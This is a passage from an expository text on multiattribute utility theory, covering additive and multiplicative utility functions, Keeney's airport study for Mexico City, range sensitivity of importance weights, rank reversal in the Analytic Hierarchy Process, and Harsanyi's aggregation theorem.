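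where y₀ is any reference level. So the second input can shift and stretch the utility of the first, but can't change its shape. In a sum, the second input can only shift it, and g(y) is always 1. Utility independence therefore falls short of what a sum needs.

### The two coin tosses

Additive independence rules out the stretching. It requires that the agent's preferences among lotteries depend only on the separate probabilities for each input, and not on how the inputs vary together. Here are two coin tosses over cost and noise:

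| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched toss | Best cost, best noise | Worst cost, worst noise |
| Mixed toss | Best cost, worst noise | Worst cost, best noise |

Both tosses give a 50% chance of the best cost and a 50% chance of the best noise level, so an agent who satisfies additive independence must be indifferent between them. An official who most wants to avoid an airport that is both very expensive and very loud will prefer the mixed toss, which guarantees one good result, while one who thinks the project is worthwhile only if it is both cheap and quiet will prefer the matched toss.

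Economists call a preference for the mixed toss "correlation aversion." They often study it with income in different years as the inputs. Standard models of saving add up a utility for each year, which implies that people are indifferent between a toss for two good years or two bad ones and a toss that guarantees one of each.

If the agent is indifferent between the two tosses at all levels of both inputs, and not only at the best and worst, then the utility function is a sum. Peter Fishburn published a general result of this kind in 1965. With two inputs, the proof takes only a few lines. Choose any reference levels x₀ and y₀, and set the utility of (x₀, y₀) to zero. For any outcome (x, y), the agent is indifferent between a toss for (x, y) or (x₀, y₀) and a toss for (x, y₀) or (x₀, y). The expected utilities are therefore equal:

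½ × U(x, y) + ½ × U(x₀, y₀) = ½ × U(x, y₀) + ½ × U(x₀, y).

Since U(x₀, y₀) is zero, doubling both sides gives

U(x, y) = U(x, y₀) + U(x₀, y).

The first term on the right depends only on x and the second only on y, so they are the two sub-utilities. Conversely, any additive utility function gives the two tosses the same expected utility, so an agent who prefers one toss to the other can't have one. With more than two inputs, the same argument splits off one input at a time.

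This proof needs much less than the theorems of Debreu and of Luce and Tukey. It works with two inputs as well as with three, and the levels may have gaps. An input with only two levels, such as whether an airport has a second runway, causes no difficulty, because the agent compares lotteries and doesn't have to find exact ties between certain outcomes. The proof also settles the common scale. Both sub-utilities are values of the same function U, so they already share a unit. (When a planner adds up utilities over several people, a condition called Pareto indifference does the same work.)

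Testing only the best and worst levels can mislead. Let x and y run from 0 to 1, and let the utility be x + y + x(1 − x) × y(1 − y). The last term is zero whenever both inputs are at an extreme, so this agent is indifferent between the matched and mixed tosses at those levels. But a toss between (½, ½) and (0, 0) has an expected utility of about 0.53, while a toss between (½, 0) and (0, ½) has only 0.50. The test at the extremes is enough if both inputs are also utility independent, because the utility function can then take very few forms.

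### Keeney's theorem

Suppose that cost and noise are each utility independent of the other, but the official may prefer one of the two tosses. Set the utility of (x₀, y₀) to zero again, and write a(x) for U(x, y₀) and b(y) for U(x₀, y). Utility independence lets us write the same utility in two ways:

U(x, y) = b(y) + g(y) × a(x)

U(x, y) = a(x) + h(x) × b(y)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

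(g(y) − 1) / b(y) = (h(x) − 1) / a(x).

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal some constant K. Then g(y) = 1 + K × b(y), and

U(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + K × a(x) × b(y).

So a single number describes everything that separates this official's utility function from a sum. If K is zero, the function is additive.

It helps to use a standard scale. Let x₀ and y₀ be the worst levels, give the best outcome a utility of 1, and let u₁ and u₂ be sub-utilities that run from 0 to 1. Then a = k₁ × u₁ and b = k₂ × u₂, where k₁ is the utility of having the first input at its best and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the reverse. When both are at their best, the formula becomes 1 = k₁ + k₂ + K × k₁ × k₂, so

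K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁ × k₂).

Three officials who each care equally about cost and noise could have these constants:

| k₁ and k₂ | K | Matched toss | Mixed toss | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 each | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Mixed |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| 0.3 each | 4.44 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Matched |

The matched toss is always worth 0.5, halfway between the best and worst outcomes. The mixed toss is worth the average of the two constants. For the first official, either good result alone gives 60% of the maximum utility, so the second adds 40%. For the third, the first good result adds 30% and the second 70%.

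Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) extends the result to three or more inputs. One of the inputs must be utility independent of all the others. This input must also form, with each other input in turn, a pair that is preferentially independent of the rest. If so, the utility function has one of two forms. Either it is additive,

U = k₁ × u₁ + k₂ × u₂ + … + kₙ × uₙ,

or it is multiplicative,

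1 + K × U = (1 + K × k₁ × u₁) × (1 + K × k₂ × u₂) × … × (1 + K × kₙ × uₙ).

Here U and every u run from 0 to 1, and each k lies between 0 and 1. K is greater than −1 and different from zero. Setting every input to its best level gives the equation that determines it:

1 + K = (1 + K × k₁) × (1 + K × k₂) × … × (1 + K × kₙ).

For the airport, this means six conditions, one of utility independence and five of preferential independence. An official can check them without considering trade-offs among more than two inputs or lotteries in which several inputs vary at once.

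It may seem surprising that utility independence for one input is enough. Suppose cost is that input. The argument for the others goes as follows:

1. Cost and noise together are preferentially independent of the other four inputs. If some change in cost makes up for a given change in noise, it does so whatever the other four are. The official can therefore convert any lottery over cost and noise into an equally good lottery over cost alone. Since cost is utility independent, the pair must be too.
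2. The same reasoning applies to cost and safety, and to every other pair that includes cost.
3. Keeney proved that if two overlapping groups of inputs are each utility independent, then so is whatever remains of one group after removing the other. Removing cost and safety from cost and noise leaves noise. Noise is therefore utility independent on its own, and so, by similar steps, are the remaining inputs.

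With every input utility independent, repeated use of the two-input argument leads to the two forms above.

### Asking for the constants

Each constant comes from comparing an airport with a lottery. For capacity, the airport has the best capacity and the worst level of the other five inputs. The lottery gives the best level of all six inputs with probability p, and otherwise the worst level of all six. The lottery's expected utility is p and the airport's utility is the constant for capacity, so the constant equals the p at which the official is indifferent between them. The same method gave vanilla ice cream its utility.

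The official can also compare two inputs without uncertainty. Suppose the official finds raising capacity from its worst level to a level with sub-utility 0.6 just as good as bringing cost from its worst level to its best. Then the constant for cost is 0.6 times the constant for capacity. This holds for both forms of the utility function, because the factors for the other inputs cancel. Keeney and Sicherman describe a common practice of using a lottery to find the largest constant and trade-offs to find the rest.

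For example, suppose the utility function has three inputs and an official gives p = 0.5 for capacity. From the official's trade-offs, the constants for cost and safety are 0.6 and 0.8 times the constant for capacity, or 0.3 and 0.4. The three constants add up to 1.2, and the equation above gives K as about −0.45.

The sum of the constants determines which form is correct. If the function is additive, setting every input to its best level gives 1 = k₁ + … + kₙ. Conversely, if the constants add up to 1, the function must be additive, because only K = 0 satisfies the equation for K. If K is positive, multiplying out the right side gives 1 + K plus further positive terms, which is more than 1 + K. If K is negative, the right side is again too large, for the same reason that the chance of avoiding several independent accidents is greater than one minus the sum of their probabilities. K lies between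 −1 and 0 when the constants add up to more than 1, and is positive when they add up to less than 1.

The tenant's weights also added up to 1, but only because the analyst had scaled them that way. Here each constant comes from a separate question, so their sum is evidence about the agent's preferences. If an official's answers add up to 1.2, dividing them all by 1.2 discards the evidence that an additive function is wrong. Keeney and Sicherman's computer program, MUFCAP, had an option to rescale the constants this way. By default, it also used an additive function with equal constants and linear sub-utilities, so that users could start calculating at once and refine the function later.

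Keeney and Sicherman wrote MUFCAP partly because they thought the lottery questions were too hard. People find it difficult to judge the most extreme levels of an input, especially when all the inputs change together. Once the user had supplied the sub-utilities and the ratios between the constants, MUFCAP could instead calculate K from two certain outcomes that the user considered equally good.

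To see how this works, take someone who cares equally about two inputs and has measured each sub-utility with lotteries over that input alone. Suppose this person finds the best of one input and the worst of the other exactly as good as a level with sub-utility 0.55 on both. With k for the common constant, the multiplicative form requires

1 + K × k = (1 + 0.55 × K × k)².

Solving gives K × k = −0.33, so K is about −0.55 and each constant is about 0.6. If the utilities had been additive, the tie would have been at 0.50. The person has revealed a preference for the mixed toss without considering a lottery over both inputs.

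For the airport, the consultants checked the independence conditions and found that the multiplicative form was appropriate. They then asked the lottery question for each of the six inputs and used trade-offs between pairs to check the answers. According to *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975), they measured the utility function of Mexico's Director of Airports, so the common scale came from one official. The inputs included the numbers of people who would lose their homes or live with the noise, and the Director's preferences determined how much those numbers mattered.

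The Ministry cared about capacity in 1975, 1985 and 1995, so the consultants gave these three years their own multiplicative utility function and used it as the sub-utility for capacity in the main function. There were therefore nine constants for eight inputs, with six in the main function and three in the capacity function. The extra constant allows for some failures of preferential independence. Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Using Multiattribute Utility Functions*, explains that a trade-off between an input inside the nested function and one outside it can depend on a third input. For example, the cost the Director would accept for more capacity in 1985 could depend on how much capacity there would be in 1995.

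### Additive for certain outcomes, multiplicative for lotteries

An agent with a multiplicative utility function still has an additive value function for certain outcomes, because logarithms turn this product into a sum, as they did with books and concerts:

ln(1 + K × U) = ln(1 + K × k₁ × u₁) + … + ln(1 + K × kₙ × uₙ).

The logarithm always exists, because K is greater than −1 and U is at most 1. If K is positive, the left side rises with U, so it ranks outcomes as U does. If K is negative, the left side falls as U rises, so we reverse the sign of every term.

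For the official with constants of 0.6, the two functions compare as follows:

| Outcome | Utility U | Value −ln(1 + K × U) |
|---|---|---|
| Both worst | 0 | 0 |
| One best, one worst | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| Both best | 1 | 0.811 |

The official prefers the mixed toss, by 0.6 to 0.5. But on the value scale, one good result is exactly half as good as two, so an analyst who treated these values as utilities would calculate an expected value of 0.405 for both tosses and wrongly conclude that the official is indifferent.

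This limits Schwarz's suggested reply to the economists who held that utility numbers only record an order. The official has an additive value function that is unique except for its unit and zero, but its numbers are not the ones that guide choices under uncertainty. To get from one to the other, we have to bend the total. If V is the value in the table, then

U = (1 − e^(−V)) / 0.56.

Equal increases in V add less and less to U, so the official is averse to risk in total value, much as someone may be averse to risk in total wealth. An official with a positive K would seek this risk, and one whose utility function is additive in the same values would be neutral to it.

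Analysts can deliberately build a utility function in two stages, first finding a value function for certain outcomes and then asking about lotteries over total value. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) includes this method in its survey. J. G. Roche's study of school budgets completed only the first stage. He interviewed nine people who ran a small school district, including the principal and the town's school committee, about how they valued the percentages of pupils reaching the expected standard in English, science, mathematics and social studies. Each pair of subjects was preferentially independent of the others, so an additive value function existed. Keeney comments that this function helps in finding a utility function but isn't necessarily suitable for decisions under uncertainty.

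### What a forced sum gets wrong

Suppose an analyst ignores the official's answers of 0.6 and 0.6 and uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The most obvious mistakes occur when the risks are related. Suppose each of three airport strategies has a 50% chance of the best cost and otherwise the worst, and the same chances for noise. In the first, cost and noise both depend on whether traffic grows as forecast, so they turn out well or badly together. In the second, they are statistically independent. In the third, one turns out well whenever the other turns out badly. The official's expected utilities are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, respectively. The analyst's weighted sum is 0.50 for all three, so the analyst misses the benefit of the third strategy, which rules out getting the worst cost and the worst noise together.

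The forced sum can also rank outcomes wrongly when there is no uncertainty. An airport with the best noise level and the worst cost has a utility of 0.60 for this official, while one with a sub-utility of 0.52 on both inputs has a utility of about 0.57. The forced sum gives them 0.50 and 0.52, which reverses the official's preference. The analyst could fix this by replacing each sub-utility with its logarithmic version from the value function, but then the sum would be wrong for lotteries over a single input. A coin toss between the best and worst cost would equal a certain cost with sub-utility 0.55, when the official had said 0.50. No choice of sub-utilities makes the sum correct for both certain outcomes and single-input lotteries.

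Keeney and Sicherman still thought that additive or multiplicative functions could be good approximations even when the conditions for them didn't hold exactly, and that results might be more sensitive to the constants than to small changes in the shape of each sub-utility. This supports using simple functions, but not replacing a multiplicative function with a sum when the answers clearly rule out a sum.

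The airport study also simplified the probabilities. To make the calculations manageable, the consultants assumed that the inputs were statistically independent. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so they could work out an expected sub-utility for each input separately and then combine them:

1 + K × E[U] = (1 + K × k₁ × E[u₁]) × … × (1 + K × kₙ × E[uₙ]),

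where E[ ] stands for the expected value. This saved a great deal of work in 1971, but it removed the kind of risk that distinguishes the matched toss from the mixed one. If heavier traffic than expected would have made the airport both noisier and slower to reach, the Director's utility function could have taken this into account, but the probabilities left it out. Keeney and Sicherman suggested that later versions of MUFCAP should allow for dependence between inputs.

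### How the conditions fared with pilots and a nurse

Keeney describes several cases in which analysts checked independence conditions with people in other jobs. For his doctoral thesis, he interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Her two inputs were shortage, the percentage of blood that doctors requested but the hospital didn't have, and outdating, the percentage that passed its legal limit of 21 days unused. Keeney confirmed the utility independence conditions with her and applied the two-input theorem directly. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, but the interviews went smoothly. He came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

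The psychologists D. B. Yntema and L. Klem studied how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings. The inputs were the cloud ceiling, from 100 to 5,000 feet, the visibility, from a quarter of a mile to five miles, and the fuel that would remain on landing, from 15 to 250 gallons. They used the multilinear form, which is more general than Keeney's and needs a separate number for every combination of best and worst levels, or eight numbers for three inputs. The trade-off between two inputs can then depend on the third, so the form can represent a pilot who values spare fuel more highly relative to cloud ceiling when the visibility is poor.

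Yntema and Klem then showed each pilot forty pairs of landing conditions, asked which was better, and compared the answers with the choices that the pilot's utility function implied. They found the agreement satisfactory. This is evidence that people can supply the numbers for a non-additive function and that the function then predicts some of their choices. It is weaker evidence against using a sum, because a simpler function might have predicted the same forty choices nearly as well. The pairs also did not test additive independence directly. A direct test would ask pilots to choose between lotteries such as the matched and mixed tosses.

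### The recommendation

The consultants built a second model to help the government decide how to proceed. It included political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course later, which the six inputs had left out. Keeney wrote that this work strongly influenced the Ministry's recommendation to the President, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear.

Sandford Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard and wrote his doctoral thesis on airport planning in Toronto, later described the recommendation. According to Borins, the Ministry wanted to close the existing airport, which the city had surrounded, and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north. Raiffa advised it to improve the existing airport before making such a large and irreversible commitment.

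The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented construction, and the government revoked the expropriation in 2001. By the time Raiffa died, the old airport could handle nearly 40 million passengers a year. Borins regards this as evidence of Raiffa's foresight, and it does support keeping options open. But we can learn little from it about the Director's utility function, because airports gained capacity from better avionics and peak-hour pricing, which would have made the old site more attractive whether the sub-utilities were added or multiplied.

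## Scoring methods that ask how important each input is

Scoring methods are quicker than the lottery questions that the consultants used in Mexico City, which few people would sit through to choose between job offers. The person choosing scores every offer on each input, giving 0 to the worst offer on that input and 1 to the best, and then rates how important each input is. An analyst divides the ratings by their total to get weights that add up to one, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

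In SMART, a well-known version by Ward Edwards, the person gives the least important input a rating of 10 and rates the others as multiples of it. The person doesn't have to work out how much of one input would make up for a loss in another, but the weights still imply such trade-offs. A rating of importance may not contain the information needed to set those trade-offs.

Whether salary is more important than holidays depends on how much each varies among the jobs on offer. If the jobs differ by £50,000 in salary and one day of holiday, almost anyone would put salary first. If they differ by £1,000 and four weeks, many people would put holidays first. Their preferences are the same in both cases, but the scores of 0 and 1 stand for different levels of salary and holiday.

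Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, give an example with flats scored from 0 to 100 on rent and on distance from work. Someone values a fall in rent from $300 to $280 exactly as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. If the range of flats makes the $20 worth 10 points and the 10 miles worth 50, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If the flats range from 5 to 15 miles from work, the same 10 miles are worth 100 points, so rent needs ten times the weight.

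### Correcting a weight for a new range

Suppose new options stretch the range of one input by a factor r, measured in units of its sub-utility. An improvement that took up a share d of the old range takes up only d/r of the new one. If the input had weight w, the improvement used to add w × d to the total. It should still add the same amount relative to the other inputs, so the new weight w′ must satisfy

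w′ × d/r = w × d, which gives w′ = r × w.

The weights no longer add up to one. If the other ranges haven't changed, the other weights still add up to 1 − w, and dividing by the new total gives

final weight = (r × w) / (r × w + 1 − w).

For example, if an input has a weight of 2/3 and its range doubles, the ratio of its weight to the weight of everything else doubles from 2:1 to 4:1, so its weight rises to 0.8. When the sub-utility is a straight line, r is the ratio of the two ranges in pounds or days, but when it is curved, doubling the range of salaries may stretch the sub-utility by a factor of less than two.

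Now take someone looking at vacancies with salaries from £30,000 to £80,000 and holidays from 20 to 40 days. Both sub-utilities are straight lines, and the whole range of salaries matters four times as much to this person as the whole range of holidays. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. Two offers arrive:

| | Salary | Holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | £41,000 | 25 days |
| Job B | £40,000 | 30 days |

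On the original scales, B is better, because A's extra £1,000 adds 0.8 × 1/50 = 0.016 while B's five extra days add 0.2 × 5/20 = 0.05. If an analyst then scores only these two jobs, A gets 1 for salary and 0 for holidays, and B gets the reverse. The salary range is now 50 times smaller and the holiday range 4 times smaller, so the weights should become 0.016 and 0.05, each divided by their total of 0.066.

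| Weights | Salary | Holidays | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Corrected | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The choice reverses even though the weights haven't changed. This would happen even if A paid only £1 more than B, because with two options the better salary always scores 1 and the worse scores 0.

Otway and Edwards made this correction in a study of sites for nuclear waste. The experts had often based their weights on ranges much larger than those of the actual sites. Because the sub-utilities were straight lines, Otway and Edwards could recalculate the weights by formula, without questioning the experts again.

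### Swing weights

Analysts can avoid the correction by asking about the range directly. In swing weighting, the person imagines an option with the worst level of every input and decides which input they would most like to raise to its best level. That improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it. For the two jobs, the person compares going from 25 to 30 days of holiday with going from £40,000 to £41,000 in salary. Someone who would give up £3,125 for the five days should rate the salary swing at 32 if the holiday swing is 100, which gives the corrected weights in the table.

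In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) define a swing rating as the difference in utility between an input's best and worst levels with everything else held fixed. It measures the same thing as a constant in the airport study, but without lotteries.

### Whether people adjust their weights

A person who rates importance might take the ranges into account without being asked to. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this with 24 psychology students at the University of Southern California, though their instructions did tell the students to consider ranges. The students used SMART to evaluate five flats and five sites for a liquefied gas plant, each with six inputs. They then did both problems again after the experimenters widened or narrowed the range of one input. For example, break-ins per year ran from 0 to 20 in one version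 and from 0 to 15 in the other.

Four students couldn't follow the instructions. The other 20 produced 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction, and 5 stayed the same. Most of the changes in the right direction were too small, and only one of the 40 weights was correct. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the required changes were typically only 0.01 to 0.05, which random variation in the answers could easily have hidden.

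The second experiment therefore used a simple problem that required a large change in the weights. The 69 students saw three cars that differed only in fuel economy and weight. The experimenter had assigned importance weights of 0.667 to fuel economy and 0.333 to car weight. Then the fuel economy of every car doubled, from 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon to 20, 40 and 60, but the scores stayed at 0, 50 and 100. As in the earlier calculation, the correct new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Of the 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and only five gave the right answer. The instructions told the other students to change the weights, and about two-thirds of those with usable answers changed them in the wrong direction. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the wording had confused this group.

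Later experiments measured the size of the adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, introduced an index that is 0 when people leave a weight unchanged and 1 when they correct it fully. The index is based on the ratio of the weight to the sum of the other weights. In the car problem, this ratio should go from 2 to 4, so a student who answered 0.75, a ratio of 3, would score 0.5.

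They found that people adjusted too little with both methods, though a regression procedure came closer than direct ratings. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. Gedenk and Sattler (2005) found the same average, with results from 0.07 to 0.73.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments comparing three ways of asking people for weights. Direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the index, swing weights scored 0.62, and trade-off questions scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer argues that people take ranges into account to the extent that a question makes them compare gains on different inputs. This supports using swing weights or trade-offs rather than importance ratings, but neither removes the error. The trade-off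 questions also led people to give the most important input more weight than the other two methods did, so the methods differed in more than their sensitivity to ranges.

Some experiments found a stronger response. When Goldstein (1990) varied the range of rents, graduate students judging flats changed their weights. The range made no difference in five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991), but it made a substantial difference in the sixth, where the inputs were leadership and interpersonal skills on invented scales that people couldn't relate to anything they knew. One explanation is that people judging familiar inputs, such as prices, already have a range in mind and ignore the one they are shown.

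### When the error changes the choice

Insufficient adjustment often does no harm. In the first experiment by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, the students' revised weights led to a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. The danger is greatest when the options are nearly equal on an input with a large weight. Monat illustrates this with three cars and a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other inputs 0.1 each:

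| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total, weights unchanged | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Total, weights partly corrected | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The totals use scores from 0 to 10 on each input. With unchanged weights, the Cavalier wins because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord, although the Accord is better in every other way. Monat assumes that the buyer had a price range of $8,000 in mind when choosing the weight of 0.7. A full correction then lowers this weight to 0.18, and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. The partial correction in the last row lowers it only to 0.51, so the Cavalier still wins. This partial correction corresponds to an index of 0.62, as high as Fischer found for swing weights.

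### Changing the scale instead of the weights

Monat proposes keeping people's importance ratings and changing the scores instead. Buyers give 0 to a price they would consider terrible and 10 to one they would consider excellent, rather than to the worst and best on offer. If these prices are $20,000 and $12,000, the three cars score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for price, and the $200 difference between them hardly matters.

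Monat tried this with 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using three similar cars costing about $23,000 each. With the wider scales and importance ratings, everyone's totals put the Accord first and the Saturn ahead of the Cavalier. With swing weights and scales based on the three cars, one person's totals did not put the Accord first, and six people's totals put the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn. Where the two methods disagreed, the median swing weight for price was 0.33, compared with 0.11 where they agreed. This suggests that some people gave price a high weight because they care about price in general, even though the question was about a $200 difference.

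The experiment doesn't show that the wider scales measure preferences better. Monat counted a ranking as correct if it matched what a reasonable buyer would be expected to prefer. But a reasonable buyer could prefer the Cavalier to the Saturn, which cost $100 more for one more mile per gallon and one more point of style. Monat also designed the problems so that scales based on the available options would do badly.

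A further difficulty is that people have to choose the ends of the wider scale. The prices that participants considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If an excellent price is $18,000, then $100 is 1/40 of the range for someone who names $22,000 and 1/420 for someone who names $60,000. If both give price the same importance rating, a $100 saving counts more than ten times as much for the first person. This is a problem unless people's ratings already reflect the ends they name. Monat believes they do, subconsciously, but admits this needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others, though Monat replies that their intuitive ranges were still tied to the options on offer.

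Trade-off questions like the tenant's avoid this particular problem, because the answers don't depend on which levels the analyst labels 0 and 1.

### Splitting an input

Importance ratings also depend on how finely an analyst divides the inputs. Suppose someone rates salary at 60 and holidays at 40. The analyst then splits salary into basic pay and bonus, and the person rates basic pay, bonus and holidays at 40 each. The two parts of salary now have two-thirds of the total weight, up from 60%, although the jobs and the person's preferences haven't changed. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found in experiments that splitting an input tends to raise its total weight.

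This differs from the tenant's mistake of counting location three times, because basic pay and bonus don't overlap. If their sub-utilities add up to the old sub-utility for salary, then raising both from worst to best must count exactly as much as raising salary did. An analyst can check this by asking about the combined improvement.

### Rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

In Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, people compare options two at a time on each input and separately rate how important each input is. The analyst converts the comparisons into scores that add up to one on each input, so an option's score is its share of the total performance of all the options on that input. Adding an option raises the total on each input and so lowers every existing score, but not by the same factor on every input.

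Belton and Gear pointed out in 1983 that adding a copy of one option can therefore change the order of the original options. The effect is easy to reproduce with numbers from Lund (1994), in *Utility Theory Violations by Multi-Criteria Hierarchical Weighting Methods*. Option 1 has a performance of 1 on the first input and 5 on the second, while option 2 has 2 and 4. The inputs have weights of 0.25 and 0.75. With only these two options, each scores 0.5:

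- Option 1: 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.75 × 5/9 = 0.5
- Option 2: 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 4/9 = 0.5

The next table shows the effect of adding a third option. The last two rows are Lund's cases, and the final column shows how many units of the first input the method treats as equal to one unit of the second.

| Third option | Option 1 | Option 2 | Higher score | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | Tie | 1.00 |
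| Copy of option 1 | 0.330 | 0.339 | Option 2 | 0.86 |
| Copy of option 2 | 0.338 | 0.331 | Option 1 | 1.15 |
| Performance of 2 and 2 | 0.391 | 0.373 | Option 1 | 1.36 |
| Performance of 0 and 4 | 0.372 | 0.397 | Option 2 | 0.69 |

Copying either option makes the other one win. In the last two rows, the third option is no better than option 2 on either input and would never be chosen, but changing its performance still changes the winner.

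The exchange rate explains why. Option 1 has one more unit of the second input and one less of the first, so it wins when a unit of the second input is worth more. One unit of an input adds its weight divided by the total performance on that input. When the third option changes from 2 and 2 to 0 and 4, the total on the first input falls from 5 to 3 and the total on the second rises from 11 to 13. The importance weights stay the same, so the exchange rate falls from 1.36 to 0.69. (When an analyst rescales the scores separately for each choice, the resulting preferences can even run in a circle.)

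Saaty defended such reversals by arguing that a copy can be relevant, since people may value something less once it is no longer unique. That is true of some purchases, but someone who cares about uniqueness can list it as another input. The reversals in the table come from dividing by different totals, so they would happen even to a person who didn't care about uniqueness.

Lund also shows that the method can go wrong without a third option. Suppose an agent's utility is half the sum of two performances, and the options are A, with 1 and 5, and B, with 2 and 3. A has the higher utility, by 3.0 to 2.5. But if the agent gives both inputs an importance of 0.5, the Analytic Hierarchy Process scores B higher, by 0.52 to 0.48. In simulations with 2 to 20 options and 2 to 10 inputs, Lund found that the option with the highest utility differed from the one the process scored highest in 4% to 13%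 of cases. These rates depend on the assumption that people's importance weights equal the value of one unit of each input. Someone who adjusted the weights to the total performance on each input would always get the right answer.

Schoner and colleagues proposed obtaining such weights by comparing performance across inputs. An analyst might ask how much better option 1's performance on the second input is than option 2's performance on the first. Lund describes a similar method that measures each input against one chosen level, such as the worst, and sets the weights by comparing those levels. As long as the levels stay fixed, a new option can't change how the existing ones compare. But Lund warns that people may find questions that compare different inputs unusual and answer them inconsistently.

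## A planner who cares about several people

In the airport study, the Director of Airports decided how much it mattered that some people would lose their homes and others would live with the noise. The study included the number of people in each of these two groups, but not their preferences. A planner who wanted to include those preferences could score each strategy with each person's own utility function and add the scores.

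In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that a planner who meets a few conditions must have a utility function of this form. The result became one of the main arguments for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Jeremy Bentham had told his readers to add up well-being. In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) points out that Bentham gave no reason for adding it rather than combining it in some other way, and that John Stuart Mill did not explicitly say it should be added.

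### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has four conditions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so person i has a utility function Uᵢ.
- The planner's preferences among the same lotteries also meet them, so the planner has a utility function W.
- The planner and all the people assign the same probabilities.
- Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

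If all four hold, there are weights β₁, …, βₙ and a constant γ such that, for every outcome x,

W(x) = β₁ × U₁(x) + β₂ × U₂(x) + … + βₙ × Uₙ(x) + γ.

The constant doesn't affect any choice, but the weights do, and nothing so far prevents them from being zero or negative. A spiteful planner who wants everyone to do as badly as possible is still indifferent whenever everyone else is, and so meets all four conditions with weights of −1. Harsanyi noted that ruling this out requires a further postulate. The usual one is strong Pareto, under which the planner prefers one lottery to another if nobody finds it worse and at least one person finds it better. D'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that everyone then gets a positive weight.

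The weights may still not be unique. If a married couple have the same utility function, the planner's preferences determine the total of their two weights but not how to divide it between them. The weights are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

### The proof on four outcomes

Suppose the planner cares about two people, Ann and Bob, and there are four outcomes. Their utilities for these outcomes, with Ann's first, are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The planner can toss a coin between the first and the last, or between the middle two:

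| | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched toss | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| Mixed toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½ | ½ |

Ann is indifferent between the two tosses, and so is Bob. By Pareto indifference, the planner must be indifferent as well, so

½ × W(1, 1) + ½ × W(0, 0) = ½ × W(1, 0) + ½ × W(0, 1).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

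W(1, 1) − W(0, 0) = [W(1, 0) − W(0, 0)] + [W(0, 1) − W(0, 0)].

The first bracket is Ann's weight, the second is Bob's, and W(0, 0) is the constant. If the planner assigns 10 to (0, 0), 13 to (1, 0) and 15 to (0, 1), the weights are 3 and 5, and (1, 1) must get 18.

The values of other outcomes follow in the same way. Suppose a fifth outcome is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob. A coin toss between this outcome and (0, 0) gives them expected utilities of 0.4 and 0.15. So does a lottery with a 40% chance of (1, 0), a 15% chance of (0, 1) and a 45% chance of (0, 0). The planner values that lottery at 0.4 × 13 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.45 × 10 = 11.95, so the coin toss must also be worth 11.95. The fifth outcome is therefore worth 13.9, which is 3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 + 10. For utilities below 0 or above 1, the planner can give the outcome a smaller probability and find a matching lottery in the same way.

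These two tosses have the same form as the ones that tested additive independence for the airport, with people in place of cost and noise. For the airport, an analyst had to ask the official which toss was better, and any answer was acceptable, but the planner's answer follows from Ann's and Bob's indifference between the tosses.

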